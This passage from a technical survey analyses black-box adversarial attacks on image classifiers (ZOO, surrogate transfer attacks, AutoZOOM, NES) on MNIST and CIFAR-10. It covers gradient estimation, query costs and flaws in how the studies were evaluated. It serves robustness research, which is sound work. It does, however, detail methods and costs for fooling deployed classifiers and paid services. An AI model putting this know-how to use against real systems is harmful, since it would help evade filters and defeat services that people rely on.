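Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.3 with FGSM gives an $L_2$ distortion of 8.4, or somewhat less if clipping to the valid range undoes part of the change. Carlini and Wagner's mean was much lower, at 1.76 for a random target class and 1.36 for the easiest. Their mean $L_\infty$ distortion for the easiest target was 0.13, less than half of FGSM's 0.3, even though this metric should favor FGSM. Carlini and Wagner also aimed at particular classes, whereas Papernot and colleagues accepted any wrong answer.

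Papernot and colleagues' success rate also rose steeply with the distortion. Against the locally trained MNIST network, attacks made with one of their surrogates fooled the target on 22.35% of images at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and on 85.22% at 0.5. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image plain grey, which would fool the target nearly 90% of the time without a surrogate.

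Papernot and colleagues ran no experiments on CIFAR-10. Their closest test used colour photographs of traffic signs at the same resolution, and the target model misclassified 64% to 69% of the images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They had rescaled the pixels by their standard deviation, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 isn't the same amount of change here as on MNIST.

The two papers measured different things because the attacks were meant for different uses. A researcher testing a defence wants to know how close the nearest adversarial example is, while an attacker facing a hidden model first needs to know whether the attack works at all. Ranking the two attacks would require running them against the same target model and measuring distortion and effort in the same way. Chen and colleagues ran both against the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in 2017 and reported the time taken in minutes.

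## The 2017 comparison: white-box, surrogate and gradient-estimation attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker who sees only a model's confidence scores can do nearly as well as one who has its weights. Their attack, ZOO ("zeroth-order optimisation"), uses Carlini and Wagner's method but estimates the gradients from the target model's outputs. On both datasets, it almost matched the white-box original in success rate and distortion, and it produced far smaller distortions than attacks that used a surrogate model. The surrogate attacks needed far fewer queries than ZOO, but which approach took less time depended on the number of images.

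### How ZOO estimates a gradient

The Carlini-Wagner attack needs the target model's logits and their exact gradients, and a black-box attacker has neither. Chen and colleagues replaced the logits with the logarithms of the confidence scores $F_i$:

$$f(x', t) = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} \log F_i(x') - \log F_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

For an untargeted attack, the inner difference is the log score of the correct class minus the highest log score among the other classes.

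They found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives nearly all its confidence to one class, and the logarithm reduces this imbalance. In fact, the difference between two log scores exactly equals the difference between their logits. Softmax divides every $e^{z_i}$ by the same sum, so the log score of a class is its logit minus a constant shared by all classes, and the constant cancels in the subtraction. Bhagoji, He and colleagues use the same fact in their own attack in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. In the four-pixel classifier from earlier, the scores for A and B are 0.5987 and 0.4013. Their logarithms are −0.513 and −0.913, which differ by 0.4, just as the logits 4.4 and 4.0 do. An attacker with precise scores can therefore compute Carlini and Wagner's hinge without seeing the logits.

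To estimate the gradient, ZOO nudges one coordinate up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the results:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues set $h = 0.0001$. This estimate, called the symmetric difference quotient, takes two queries per coordinate. In the four-pixel example, A's lead is 0.4004 when the first pixel is raised by $h$ and 0.3996 when it is lowered by $h$. Dividing the difference, 0.0008, by $2h = 0.0002$ gives 4, the pixel's true weight. On a curved function, the estimate has an error proportional to $h^2$. Chen and colleagues argue that some error does little harm, since FGSM succeeds using only the signs of the gradient.

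Such a small step requires scores with enough decimal places. The two nudges change A's score to 0.59878 and 0.59859, so a service that rounded to three decimals would return 0.599 both times, and the estimated gradient would be zero. A larger step could help. In tests by Bhagoji and colleagues, attacks on MNIST with the logit-based loss succeeded about equally often for any step from 0.0001 to 0.01.

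### Updating 128 coordinates at a time

An attacker who estimated the full gradient this way would need 1,568 queries on MNIST, or 6,144 on CIFAR-10, before changing a single pixel. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406, which *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes as intractable. *Prior Convictions* (2018) credits Chen and colleagues with the first black-box attack built on this basic estimator, and notes that the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the number of coordinates.

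Their way around the problem was coordinate descent, which improves a few coordinates at a time:

1. Pick 128 coordinates at random.
2. Send the target model two altered images for each, or 256 queries in all.
3. Estimate the 128 derivatives and update those coordinates only.
4. Pick another 128 and repeat.

ZOO-ADAM keeps two running averages for each coordinate, $m_i$ of its estimated derivatives and $v_i$ of their squares. It changes the coordinate by about $-\eta\, m_i / \sqrt{v_i}$, with a step size $\eta$ of 0.01. On the first update to a coordinate, the ratio is 1 or −1, so the coordinate moves by 0.01 regardless of the derivative's size, much like a small FGSM step. Later steps are smaller where the estimates keep changing sign. Each coordinate has its own update counter because coordinates are selected at random, and some are updated more often than others.

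A variant called ZOO-Newton also estimates how sharply the loss curves along each coordinate. This takes only one more query per iteration, for the unaltered image, because the attack already has the loss on either side of it. Where the curvature is positive, ZOO-Newton divides the gradient by it to choose the step. Chen and colleagues found that ZOO-ADAM usually took less time and ended with less distortion than ZOO-Newton.

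ZOO also could not use Carlini and Wagner's $\tanh$ substitution, which keeps pixels within the valid range, on MNIST. The substitution is almost flat near pure black and pure white, where most MNIST pixels lie, so the estimated gradients vanished. ZOO clips MNIST pixels after each update instead. On CIFAR-10, where few pixels are at the extremes, the substitution made the attack converge faster, so ZOO keeps it there.

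### The experiment and its results

Chen and colleagues attacked networks built to Carlini and Wagner's designs and ran everything on one Nvidia K80 graphics card. They made untargeted attacks on 200 random test images from each dataset. For the targeted attacks, they used 100 correctly classified images and tried all nine wrong classes for each, 900 attacks in total.

The white-box attack and ZOO both tried up to nine values of the constant $c$. For each value, the white-box attack ran up to 1,000 iterations, and ZOO ran up to 3,000 on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks ended a run early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations.

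The surrogate attack followed Papernot and colleagues' procedure, starting from 150 test images and running five rounds. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker could not count on. FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and the Carlini-Wagner attack were then each run on the surrogate. The Carlini-Wagner attack used a margin $\kappa$ of 20 to improve transfer and up to 2,000 iterations per value of $c$.

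The tables give Chen and colleagues' results, with times in minutes per attack. Training the surrogate took a further 6.16 minutes on MNIST and 7.81 minutes on CIFAR-10.

| MNIST | Untargeted: success | Mean $L_2$ | Minutes | Targeted: success | Mean $L_2$ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, white-box | 100% | 1.48 | 0.48 | 100% | 2.01 | 0.53 |
| ZOO-ADAM | 100% | 1.50 | 1.38 | 98.9% | 1.99 | 1.62 |
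| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 1.52 | 2.75 | 98.9% | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Surrogate + Carlini-Wagner | 33.3% | 3.61 | 0.76 | 26.74% | 5.27 | 0.80 |
| Surrogate + FGSM | 40.6% | – | under 0.001 | 7.48% | – | under 0.001 |

| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted: success | Mean $L_2$ | Minutes | Targeted: success | Mean $L_2$ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, white-box | 100% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 |
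| ZOO-ADAM | 100% | 0.20 | 3.43 | 96.8% | 0.40 | 3.95 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 0.24 | 4.41 | 97.0% | 0.54 | 4.40 |
| Surrogate + Carlini-Wagner | 25.3% | 2.97 | 0.47 | 5.3% | 5.74 | 0.49 |
| Surrogate + FGSM | 76.1% | – | under 0.001 | 11.48% | – | under 0.001 |

In the untargeted tests, ZOO-ADAM's mean distortion was higher than the white-box attack's by 1% on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10. The larger gap on CIFAR-10 is probably due to the iteration limits. ZOO updates each MNIST pixel about 490 times on average in 3,000 iterations, but each CIFAR-10 colour value about 42 times in 1,000 iterations. The white-box attack can update every coordinate 1,000 times. ZOO took about 3 times as long as the white-box attack on MNIST and 17 times as long on CIFAR-10.

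The white-box figures are 6% to 15% above the means Carlini and Wagner reported for their own attack, which were 1.36 and 1.76 on MNIST and 0.17 and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. The images differed, so the search settings may not fully explain the gap. Still, the safer reading is that ZOO nearly matched a fairly short run of the white-box attack.

The surrogate attacks did much worse than ZOO. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, the surrogate's untargeted examples had 2.4 times ZOO's distortion on MNIST and 15 times on CIFAR-10, and most of them failed.

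### Spreading the training time over many images

The times in the surrogate rows have two parts, and adding them up gives the cost of attacking a single image. An attacker with more images trains the surrogate only once. If training takes $S$ minutes, each attack takes $a$ minutes, and the attacker tries $N$ images, then

$$\text{cost per attempt} = \frac{S}{N} + a, \qquad \text{cost per success} = \frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{S}{N} + a\right),$$

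where $p$ is the success rate. ZOO has no set-up cost, so $S = 0$ and its cost per attempt is simply $a$.

For untargeted attacks on MNIST, the surrogate with Carlini-Wagner takes less time per attempt than ZOO-ADAM once $6.16/N + 0.76$ falls below 1.38, which happens at the tenth image. But only a third of the surrogate's attempts succeed. Even with no training time, each success would take $0.76/0.333 = 2.28$ minutes, so ZOO is faster per success for any number of images. On CIFAR-10, where ZOO is slower, the surrogate is faster per attempt from the third image and per success from the twentieth. Over the experiment's 200 images, it took 2.0 minutes per success, compared with ZOO's 3.4.

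The same calculation for every surrogate row gives the following thresholds. In the targeted tests, an attempt is one image with one target class.

| Surrogate attack compared with ZOO-ADAM | Cheaper per attempt from | Cheaper per success from |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, MNIST, untargeted | 10 | never |
| Carlini-Wagner, MNIST, targeted | 8 | never |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 3 | 20 |
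| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10, targeted | 3 | never |
| FGSM, MNIST, untargeted | 5 | 11 |
| FGSM, MNIST, targeted | 4 | 51 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 3 | 3 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10, targeted | 2 | 17 |

FGSM takes almost no time once the surrogate is trained, so with enough images it always ends up taking less time per successful attack, even at a success rate of 7%. This comparison does not account for distortion.

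The "never" entries depend on the surrogate's success rate, $p$. With unlimited images, the surrogate takes less time per success than ZOO whenever $p$ exceeds ZOO's success rate multiplied by the ratio of the surrogate's attack time to ZOO's. For untargeted Carlini-Wagner, the required rate is 55% on MNIST and 14% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' surrogate reached 33% and 25%. A better surrogate could therefore have reversed the MNIST result without any change to ZOO.

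### When one particular image has to be fooled

Average effort per success is a suitable measure for an attacker who needs some number of misclassified images and doesn't care which ones, such as a spammer with thousands of pictures to get past a filter, but not for one who needs a particular image to be misclassified. A 33% success rate for the surrogate attack means that it failed on two thirds of the images. Running it again with the same surrogate and settings will mostly fail on the same ones, so an attacker can't count on three attempts being enough for a given image. ZOO succeeded on every image in the untargeted tests.

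An attacker who must fool every image could try the surrogate first and use ZOO on the failures. With ZOO taking $z$ minutes and always succeeding, the average cost is

$$\frac{S}{N} + a + (1 - p)\,z.$$

This is less than $z$ exactly when $S/N + a$ is less than $pz$, the same condition as for time per success. Trying the surrogate first therefore starts to save time at the same thresholds, 20 images for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 and 11 for FGSM on MNIST. For Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 the saving is small, at most 12% with unlimited images, and the quarter of the images fooled on the first try would have about 15 times the usual distortion.

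### The same experiment counted in queries

Chen and colleagues reported no query counts, so the following figures are upper bounds derived from their settings. ZOO-ADAM uses 256 queries per iteration to estimate gradients. Early stopping will have kept most attacks below these bounds.

| Queries to the target model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO-ADAM, one value of $c$ | up to 768,000 per image | up to 256,000 per image |
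| ZOO-ADAM, nine values of $c$ | up to 6.9 million per image | up to 2.3 million per image |
| Surrogate training | up to 4,800 in total | up to 4,800 in total |

Bhagoji and colleagues later put ZOO's query count at around 1.5 million per image on MNIST and 510,000 on CIFAR-10, almost exactly what two full-length rounds would take.

The surrogate figure comes from Papernot and colleagues' formula, which gives $150 \times 2^5 = 4{,}800$ labels. In their algorithm as printed, the attacker never labels the last doubled set and would need only 2,400 labels. After training, each image takes one more query to check whether the attack worked, so 200 images take at most 5,000 queries in total, or about 75 per success on MNIST and 99 on CIFAR-10.

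Even ZOO's shortest possible attack takes more queries than an untargeted surrogate attack on a single image. Under the stated stopping rule, a round ends early only after 100 iterations without progress, so ZOO needs at least 25,600 queries. The surrogate attack needs at most 4,801, or about 14,400 per success on MNIST and 19,000 on CIFAR-10 after dividing by the success rate. It also needs only labels, whereas ZOO needs precise scores for every query.

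On MNIST, then, ZOO always takes fewer minutes per success than the surrogate with Carlini-Wagner, even though it always uses more queries. This is because Chen and colleagues ran the target model on their own graphics card, which processes small images in large batches. At an estimated 1.5 million queries in 1.38 minutes, the model processed about 18,000 queries a second. ZOO's limit on MNIST is 384 times the white-box attack's limit of 18,000 passes through the target, yet ZOO took less than three times as long.

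If a remote service took a tenth of a second to answer and the attacker sent one query at a time, ZOO's 1.5 million queries for one MNIST image would take 42 hours, and its 510,000 for a CIFAR-10 image would take 14 hours. Labelling all 4,800 training images for the surrogate would take eight minutes. An attacker could send queries in parallel if the service allowed it, but even a very short delay per query could erase ZOO's time advantage. With unlimited images, ZOO is 54 seconds faster per success on MNIST than the surrogate with Carlini-Wagner, or 36 microseconds for each of its 1.5 million queries.

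Running time is a fair measure for a researcher testing a model without computing its gradients, but the query counts are much closer to the real cost of attacking a paid service.

### Distortion averaged over successes

The mean distortions in the tables presumably cover only successful attacks. This is a common convention, and *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this average the "conditional average distortion", on the grounds that distortion has no meaning for a failure. But as in the earlier example of five easy and five hard images, averaging only over successes makes an attack look better if it fails on the hard images.

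If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of the images, with mean distortion $D_s$, and would have needed a mean of $D_f$ on the rest, its mean over all the images would be

$$D = p\,D_s + (1 - p)\,D_f.$$

A table of this kind gives only $D_s$.

In the targeted MNIST tests, ZOO-ADAM's mean distortion was slightly lower than the white-box attack's, at 1.987 against 2.007, but this difference should be ignored because the two means cover different sets of attacks. ZOO failed on 1.1% of the attacks, or about ten of the 900, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them. If the white-box attack needed a mean distortion of more than 3.76 on those ten, it was better on the 890 where both succeeded. Ten unusually hard pairs, such as a 1 to be classified as an 8, could plausibly need that much. A real advantage for ZOO would also be odd, since an attacker with exact gradients has strictly more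 information.

The imbalance is much larger between ZOO and the surrogate, but here it strengthens the conclusion. ZOO's untargeted mean distortion of 1.50 on MNIST covers every image, while the surrogate's 3.61 covers only the third on which it succeeded. If those images were also easy for ZOO, its mean distortion on them was below 1.50, and the surrogate's was more than 2.4 times as high.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, which avoids the problem. They also suggest setting a distortion threshold and counting anything beyond it as a failure. The median is also safer than the mean because it can include failures as infinitely distant. By that measure, the surrogate attack with Carlini-Wagner would have an infinite median on both datasets, since it succeeded on fewer than half the images. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) keeps the conditional average but adds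 the probability of success at each distortion limit and the time per attack. Chen and colleagues' paper gives no curve of success against distortion, and a mean and a success rate are not enough to reconstruct one.

Average query counts can have the same bias. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) allows each attack up to 10,000 queries per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It averages the count over successes only and lists the failure rate in a separate column. An attack that fooled half the images in 100 queries each and used all 10,000 on each of the others would have a reported average of 100, but it would have used an average of 5,050 queries per image, or 10,100 per success.

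*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that researchers still test attacks on different models and with incompatible measures. Some report the success rate at a fixed distortion limit, while others report the median distortion. The paper favours using the full robustness curve, where a smaller area under the curve means a stronger attack.

### FGSM at a distortion of 0.4

Chen and colleagues left the $L_2$ column blank for FGSM because it is an $L_\infty$ attack, but they still listed its success rates alongside those of attacks that minimise $L_2$. Moving every MNIST pixel by 0.4 gives an $L_2$ distortion of 11.2 before clipping. Clipping reduces this considerably, since darkening a black pixel has no effect. In Bhagoji and colleagues' MNIST tests at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, FGSM images had an average distortion of 6.2 to 6.3, about three quarters of the unclipped 8.4. The same proportion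 at 0.4 would give around 8.3, which is more than five times ZOO's mean and close to the median distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class (just under 9).

On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the common limit of 8/255 and twice the noise level that Carlini and colleagues say makes most images unrecognisable. It lets an attacker move every pixel into the narrow band of greys between 0.4 and 0.6. A 76.1% success rate is unimpressive with a limit this loose. Chen and colleagues say that FGSM sometimes beat the Carlini-Wagner attack on the surrogate because FGSM added much more noise.

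Targeted FGSM succeeded 7.48% of the time on MNIST and 11.48% on CIFAR-10. These rates are close to chance, since a classifier guessing at random among ten classes would pick the attacker's target class 10% of the time. With success rates this low, it matters little that each success takes few resources.

A fairer comparison would have run FGSM at many values of $\varepsilon$ and kept the smallest successful distortion for each image. *Walking on the Edge* does this when it compares fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones.

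### A surrogate trained on little data

The surrogate's low success rates reflect this particular surrogate more than transfer attacks in general. Papernot and colleagues used the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.4, 150 seed images and a surrogate with the target's architecture, and they fooled their own MNIST network on 75.74% of images, compared with 40.6% here. However, they ran six rounds instead of five, which doubles the training set, and attacked a different network. Carlini and Wagner achieved nearly 100% transfer at a margin of 20 with a surrogate trained on half the MNIST training set, whereas the surrogate grown from 150 images achieved 33.3% at the same margin.

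Bhagoji and colleagues tested surrogates that were trained on far more data and had different architectures from the target. The table gives the attack success rates with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The ranges cover two loss functions.

| Transfer attack by Bhagoji and colleagues | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 66.3–80.8% | 74.5–76.6% |
| Iterated FGSM, untargeted | 88.5–89.8% | 98.9–99.0% |
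| Iterated FGSM, targeted | 46.5–54.5% | 71.8–80.3% |

On CIFAR-10, single-step FGSM matched the 76.1% success rate in Chen and colleagues' table with a thirteenth of the $L_\infty$ distortion, and repeated steps succeeded on nearly every image. These success rates are well above the 55% and 14% that a surrogate attack needs to take less time per success than ZOO in the long run, if the attack itself takes no longer.

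Set-up would take longer, however. Bhagoji and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR-10 network for 167,000 steps of 128 images, about 21 million images in total, which would almost certainly take longer than eight minutes on a K80. The attacker would also need the training data. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that ZOO beats surrogate attacks therefore holds for an attacker with 150 images and a target that answers unlimited queries, but not for one who can train on the same public dataset as the target's owner. *Stochastic Substitute Training* still started from 150 test images, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, when it used the surrogate attack as its black-box test of several defences.

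### Which images the rates cover

A success rate over 200 images must be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, but the surrogate's untargeted rates are 40.6%, 33.3%, 76.1% and 25.3%. Three of its four targeted rates also don't match any whole number of successes out of 900 attacks, while all of ZOO's targeted rates do. The surrogate rows must therefore cover a different number of images or average several runs, and the paper doesn't specify which.

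Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, describes a comparison in which such a mismatch made the weaker attack look stronger. DeepSec reported success rates of 39% for a single-step attack and 16.3% for its stronger iterated version, but the first rate covered only the 134 images that had already fooled an undefended model, and the second covered all 1,000. The single-step attack succeeded on about 52 images and the iterated one on 163. Carlini calls such rates "fundamentally incomparable". The mismatch in Chen and colleagues' table may be harmless, but it weakens any conclusion that rests on a few percentage points.

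Images that the target already misclassified could matter more. Chen and colleagues mention skipping these only for the targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network was about 80% accurate, so it may have misclassified some 40 of the 200 images in the untargeted test before any attack. If those images stayed in and counted as successes, they would account for about 20 percentage points of the surrogate attack's 25.3% success rate. Its rate on correctly classified images would then be roughly 7%, close to its targeted rate of 5.3%, and CIFAR-10 would have no threshold instead of one at 20 images. Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by computing the success rate only over correctly classified images, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) does.

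The results also have no error bars. With 200 images, a success rate of 33% has a 95% margin of about 6.5 points either way from sampling alone, and a surrogate trained from a different random start could transfer better or worse. When Carlini ran the DeepSec platform's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. FGSM's seven-point lead over Carlini-Wagner on the MNIST surrogate could easily be noise, but the gap between ZOO's 100% and the surrogate's 33.3% is too large to be noise.

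### ZOO after 2017

ZOO showed that confidence scores are nearly as useful as weights to an attacker with enough queries. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) cut ZOO's mean query count by at least 93% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The original ZOO code, IBM's *ZOO-Attack*, has been a read-only archive since July 2024.

Software libraries still include the attack as a baseline, but often with very different settings. Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* defaults to 20 iterations, one coordinate per iteration and ten values of $c$, with a nudge $h$ of 0.2 instead of 0.0001. A large nudge makes sense for decision trees, whose scores don't respond to tiny changes. On an MNIST network, these defaults would limit the gradient estimates to 400 queries and let the attack change at most 20 of the 784 pixels for each value of $c$. The 2017 settings allowed 6.9 million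 queries, about 17,000 times as many, so a low success rate for "ZOO" in a recent table may be due only to the default settings.

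## From minutes to queries: attacks that read confidence scores, 2018–2020

ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack's distortion, but it took an estimated 510,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image. Within three years, other attacks that read the same confidence scores had cut this to a few thousand queries, then a few hundred. The best known are AutoZOOM, NES and Square Attack. Their published query counts come from different networks, attack goals and distortion limits. AutoZOOM's largest reported reduction in queries is also smaller when ZOO runs at the same setting.

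### Why researchers began to count queries

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, leave running time out of their evaluation. They argue that it reflects the attacker's hardware more than the quality of the attack, and that the number of queries is the realistic measure because commercial classification services respond slowly, limit how many requests a customer can send, and charge for them.

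The revised version of their paper, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reports that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, ZOO's 510,000 queries for one CIFAR-10 image would cost about $1,220, and its 1.5 million for one MNIST image about $3,600. The limit on queries matters less to an attacker who owns a copy of the system. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a self-driving car apart and feeds its classifier as many inputs as they like.

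### Gradients from random directions

ZOO measures the slope of the loss along one coordinate at a time. AutoZOOM and NES measure it along random directions that change every coordinate at once. If $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\beta$ is a small step, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = b \cdot \frac{f(x + \beta u) - f(x)}{\beta} \cdot u,$$

where $b$ is a scaling factor. The fraction is the slope along $u$, and multiplying it by $u$ turns it back into a change to the image.

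In the four-pixel classifier, A leads B by 0.4 on the image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the true gradient of that lead is (4, 4, −4, −4). With $u$ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), $\beta = 0.01$ and $b = 1$, the lead rises to 0.44, so the slope is 4 and the estimate is (2, 2, 2, −2), which has three of the four signs right. A different random direction could have given the exact gradient, as (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) does, or zero, as (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) does.

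Averaging over $q$ random directions reduces the error. Suppose the loss is linear near the image, with gradient $g$ in $d$ dimensions. A single estimate with $b = 1$ then averages $g/d$, because a random direction has no preferred axis, and its squared length averages $\|g\|^2/d$. Two independent estimates have an average inner product of $\|g\|^2/d^2$. Together these give the expected squared error:

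$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{g} - g\|^2}{\|g\|^2} = 1 - \frac{2b}{d} + \frac{b^2(d + q - 1)}{q\,d^2}.$$

The best choice of $b$ is $qd/(d+q-1)$, which brings the error down to

$$\frac{d-1}{d+q-1}.$$

With one direction, the error is 75% on the four-pixel image, 99.87% on MNIST and 99.97% on CIFAR-10. Guessing that the gradient is zero would give an error of 100%, so an attacker learns almost nothing about a real image's gradient from one random direction. Halving the error takes 783 directions on MNIST and 3,071 on CIFAR-10. With about the same number of queries, an attacker could nudge each coordinate once and recover the gradient of a linear function exactly.

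Random directions are therefore a poor way to get an accurate gradient, but they let the attacker move the entire image after two queries. Suppose that all $n$ entries of the gradient have the same size $m$, and that each update changes a coordinate by $s$. With two queries along one coordinate, the attacker can lower the loss by $ms$. With two queries along a random pattern of pluses and minuses, the attacker can find which direction along the pattern lowers the loss, and a step that way lowers it by about $0.8\sqrt{n}\,ms$ on average. With 196 coordinates, that is 11 times as much. The step is also 14 times as long in $L_2$, so it adds more distortion, most of which has no net effect on the loss.

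Tu and colleagues, who developed AutoZOOM, prove an error bound that also covers curved functions. At their setting, $b = q$, its main term is about $4\|g\|^2$ for small $q$, or four times the error of guessing zero, so it is a very weak guarantee. They also cite a more useful standard result, that the error remaining after $T$ steps of this kind of optimisation shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/T}$. The number of steps needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, $d$.

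### AutoZOOM

AutoZOOM uses ZOO's loss function but searches for the change to the image in a smaller space. On MNIST it optimises a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 numbers instead of 784. On CIFAR-10 it optimises an 8 by 8 grid in three colours, or 192 numbers instead of 3,072. A "decoder" enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The decoder can be a simple bilinear resizer, which interpolates between neighbouring values, or half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. The attack then proceeds as follows:

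1. Start with a grid of zeros.
2. Draw one random direction in the small space and estimate the gradient from two queries.
3. Update the grid with Adam, enlarge it and add it to the image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the target model assigns the image to the chosen class.
5. From then on, average over $q$ directions at each step, for $q + 1$ queries, to reduce the distortion.

The first phase can use crude estimates because it only has to cross the class boundary. On ImageNet, raising $q$ in the second phase lowered the final distortion, but going beyond $q = 4$ helped little. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues found that a single direction gave distortions similar to ZOO's, so their main results on these datasets don't depend on using extra directions in the second phase.

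Searching the smaller space saved fewer queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than the theory suggests. If queries grew in proportion to dimensions, searching a quarter of the dimensions on MNIST would save 75% of queries, and searching a sixteenth on CIFAR-10 would save 94%. The measured saving was 35% to 40% on both datasets, compared with at least 95% on ImageNet.

The main experiment used Carlini and Wagner's networks. Tu and colleagues say they attacked 50 correctly classified images from each dataset, with all nine wrong classes as targets, but other details in the paper suggest 100 images. One reported success rate is 99.89%, which fits 899 successes in 900 attacks but is impossible with the 450 attacks that 50 images would give. They also trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder on 9,900 of the 10,000 test images and kept the other 100 for the attacks.

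### The reported savings recomputed

AutoZOOM's results depend on the starting value of a weight $\lambda$, which plays the same role as Carlini and Wagner's $c$. Tu and colleagues tried 0.1, 1 and 10, and measured every saving against ZOO at 0.1, where ZOO is slowest. The table compares ZOO with the autoencoder version of AutoZOOM. "Same distortion" means the mean number of queries needed to get below a fixed distortion threshold.

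| Comparison | ZOO | AutoZOOM | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first success, ZOO at $\lambda = 0.1$ and AutoZOOM at 10 (as reported) | 35,738 | 510 | 98.6% |
| MNIST, first success, both at 10 | 13,325 | 510 | 96.2% |
| MNIST, same distortion, both at 10 | 41,302 | 4,855 | 88.2% |
| MNIST, same distortion, each at its best $\lambda$ | 31,322 | 1,971 | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, first success, ZOO at $\lambda = 0.1$ and AutoZOOM at 10 (as reported) | 25,538 | 259 | 99.0% |
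| CIFAR-10, first success, both at 10 | 10,015 | 259 | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, same distortion, both at 10 | 10,785 | 991 | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, same distortion, each at its best $\lambda$ | 10,785 | 346 | 96.8% |

A saving of 98.6% means 70 times fewer queries, and one of 88.2% means 8.5 times fewer. AutoZOOM is more efficient in every row. The fairest comparison is probably between the attacks at their best settings, since an attacker would tune both. At those settings, AutoZOOM uses 16 times fewer queries on MNIST and 31 times fewer on CIFAR-10.

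The schedule for $\lambda$ seems to partly explain why the ZOO baseline is slow. All the attacks multiply $\lambda$ by ten after every 100 iterations without a success. Those 100 iterations take 25,600 queries for ZOO but only 200 for AutoZOOM with one direction, so ZOO uses far more queries before each increase if $\lambda$ starts too low. On MNIST, ZOO's mean query count is 22,400 higher when $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 than when it starts at 10, which is close to the 25,600 queries needed for one increase.

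The reported comparison also leaves out distortion. At first success, AutoZOOM's mean distortion was 2.1 times that of the slow ZOO baseline on CIFAR-10 and a third higher on MNIST. A smaller problem is that the stated settings don't match some of the query counts. Tu and colleagues give a limit of 1,000 iterations for all methods, which would allow AutoZOOM 2,000 queries with one direction per iteration, but some of its mean query counts are higher. The runs must have been longer, or used more directions, than the description suggests.

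These counts exclude training the autoencoder, which took 50,000 extra digits for MNIST and the 9,900 test images for CIFAR-10. Training needs no queries, but it needs time and suitable images. With the bilinear resizer, which needs no training, AutoZOOM took 612 queries on MNIST and 624 on CIFAR-10 at $\lambda = 10$. The autoencoder saves about 102 queries per attack on MNIST and 365 on CIFAR-10. If each query takes 0.1 seconds and training takes an hour, the saved queries make up for the training time after about 350 attacks on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10. Tu and colleagues recommend the resizer for testing models.

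Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries. AutoZOOM with the resizer needed a mean of 99 queries on MNIST and 86 on CIFAR-10 for its first success, while ZOO needed 7,857 and 3,958. Both attacks used the same $\lambda$ in this comparison, so a slow baseline doesn't explain the savings of about 98% to 99%.

### NES

NES stands for "natural evolution strategies", a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. As Ilyas and colleagues use it, it amounts to a random-direction estimate inside PGD. The attack adds Gaussian noise to the image, subtracts the same noise from it, and compares the two scores:

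$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n/2} \left[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\right] u_i.$$

Here $F$ is the function that the attack maximises, such as the log score of the target class, $n$ is the number of queries, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* uses $\sigma = 0.001$ and 50 queries per estimate, which give 25 directions. On CIFAR-10, by the error formula above, even the best-scaled estimate from 25 directions would have a squared error of about 99%. PGD still makes progress because, over many steps, the errors partly cancel while the small correct part adds up.

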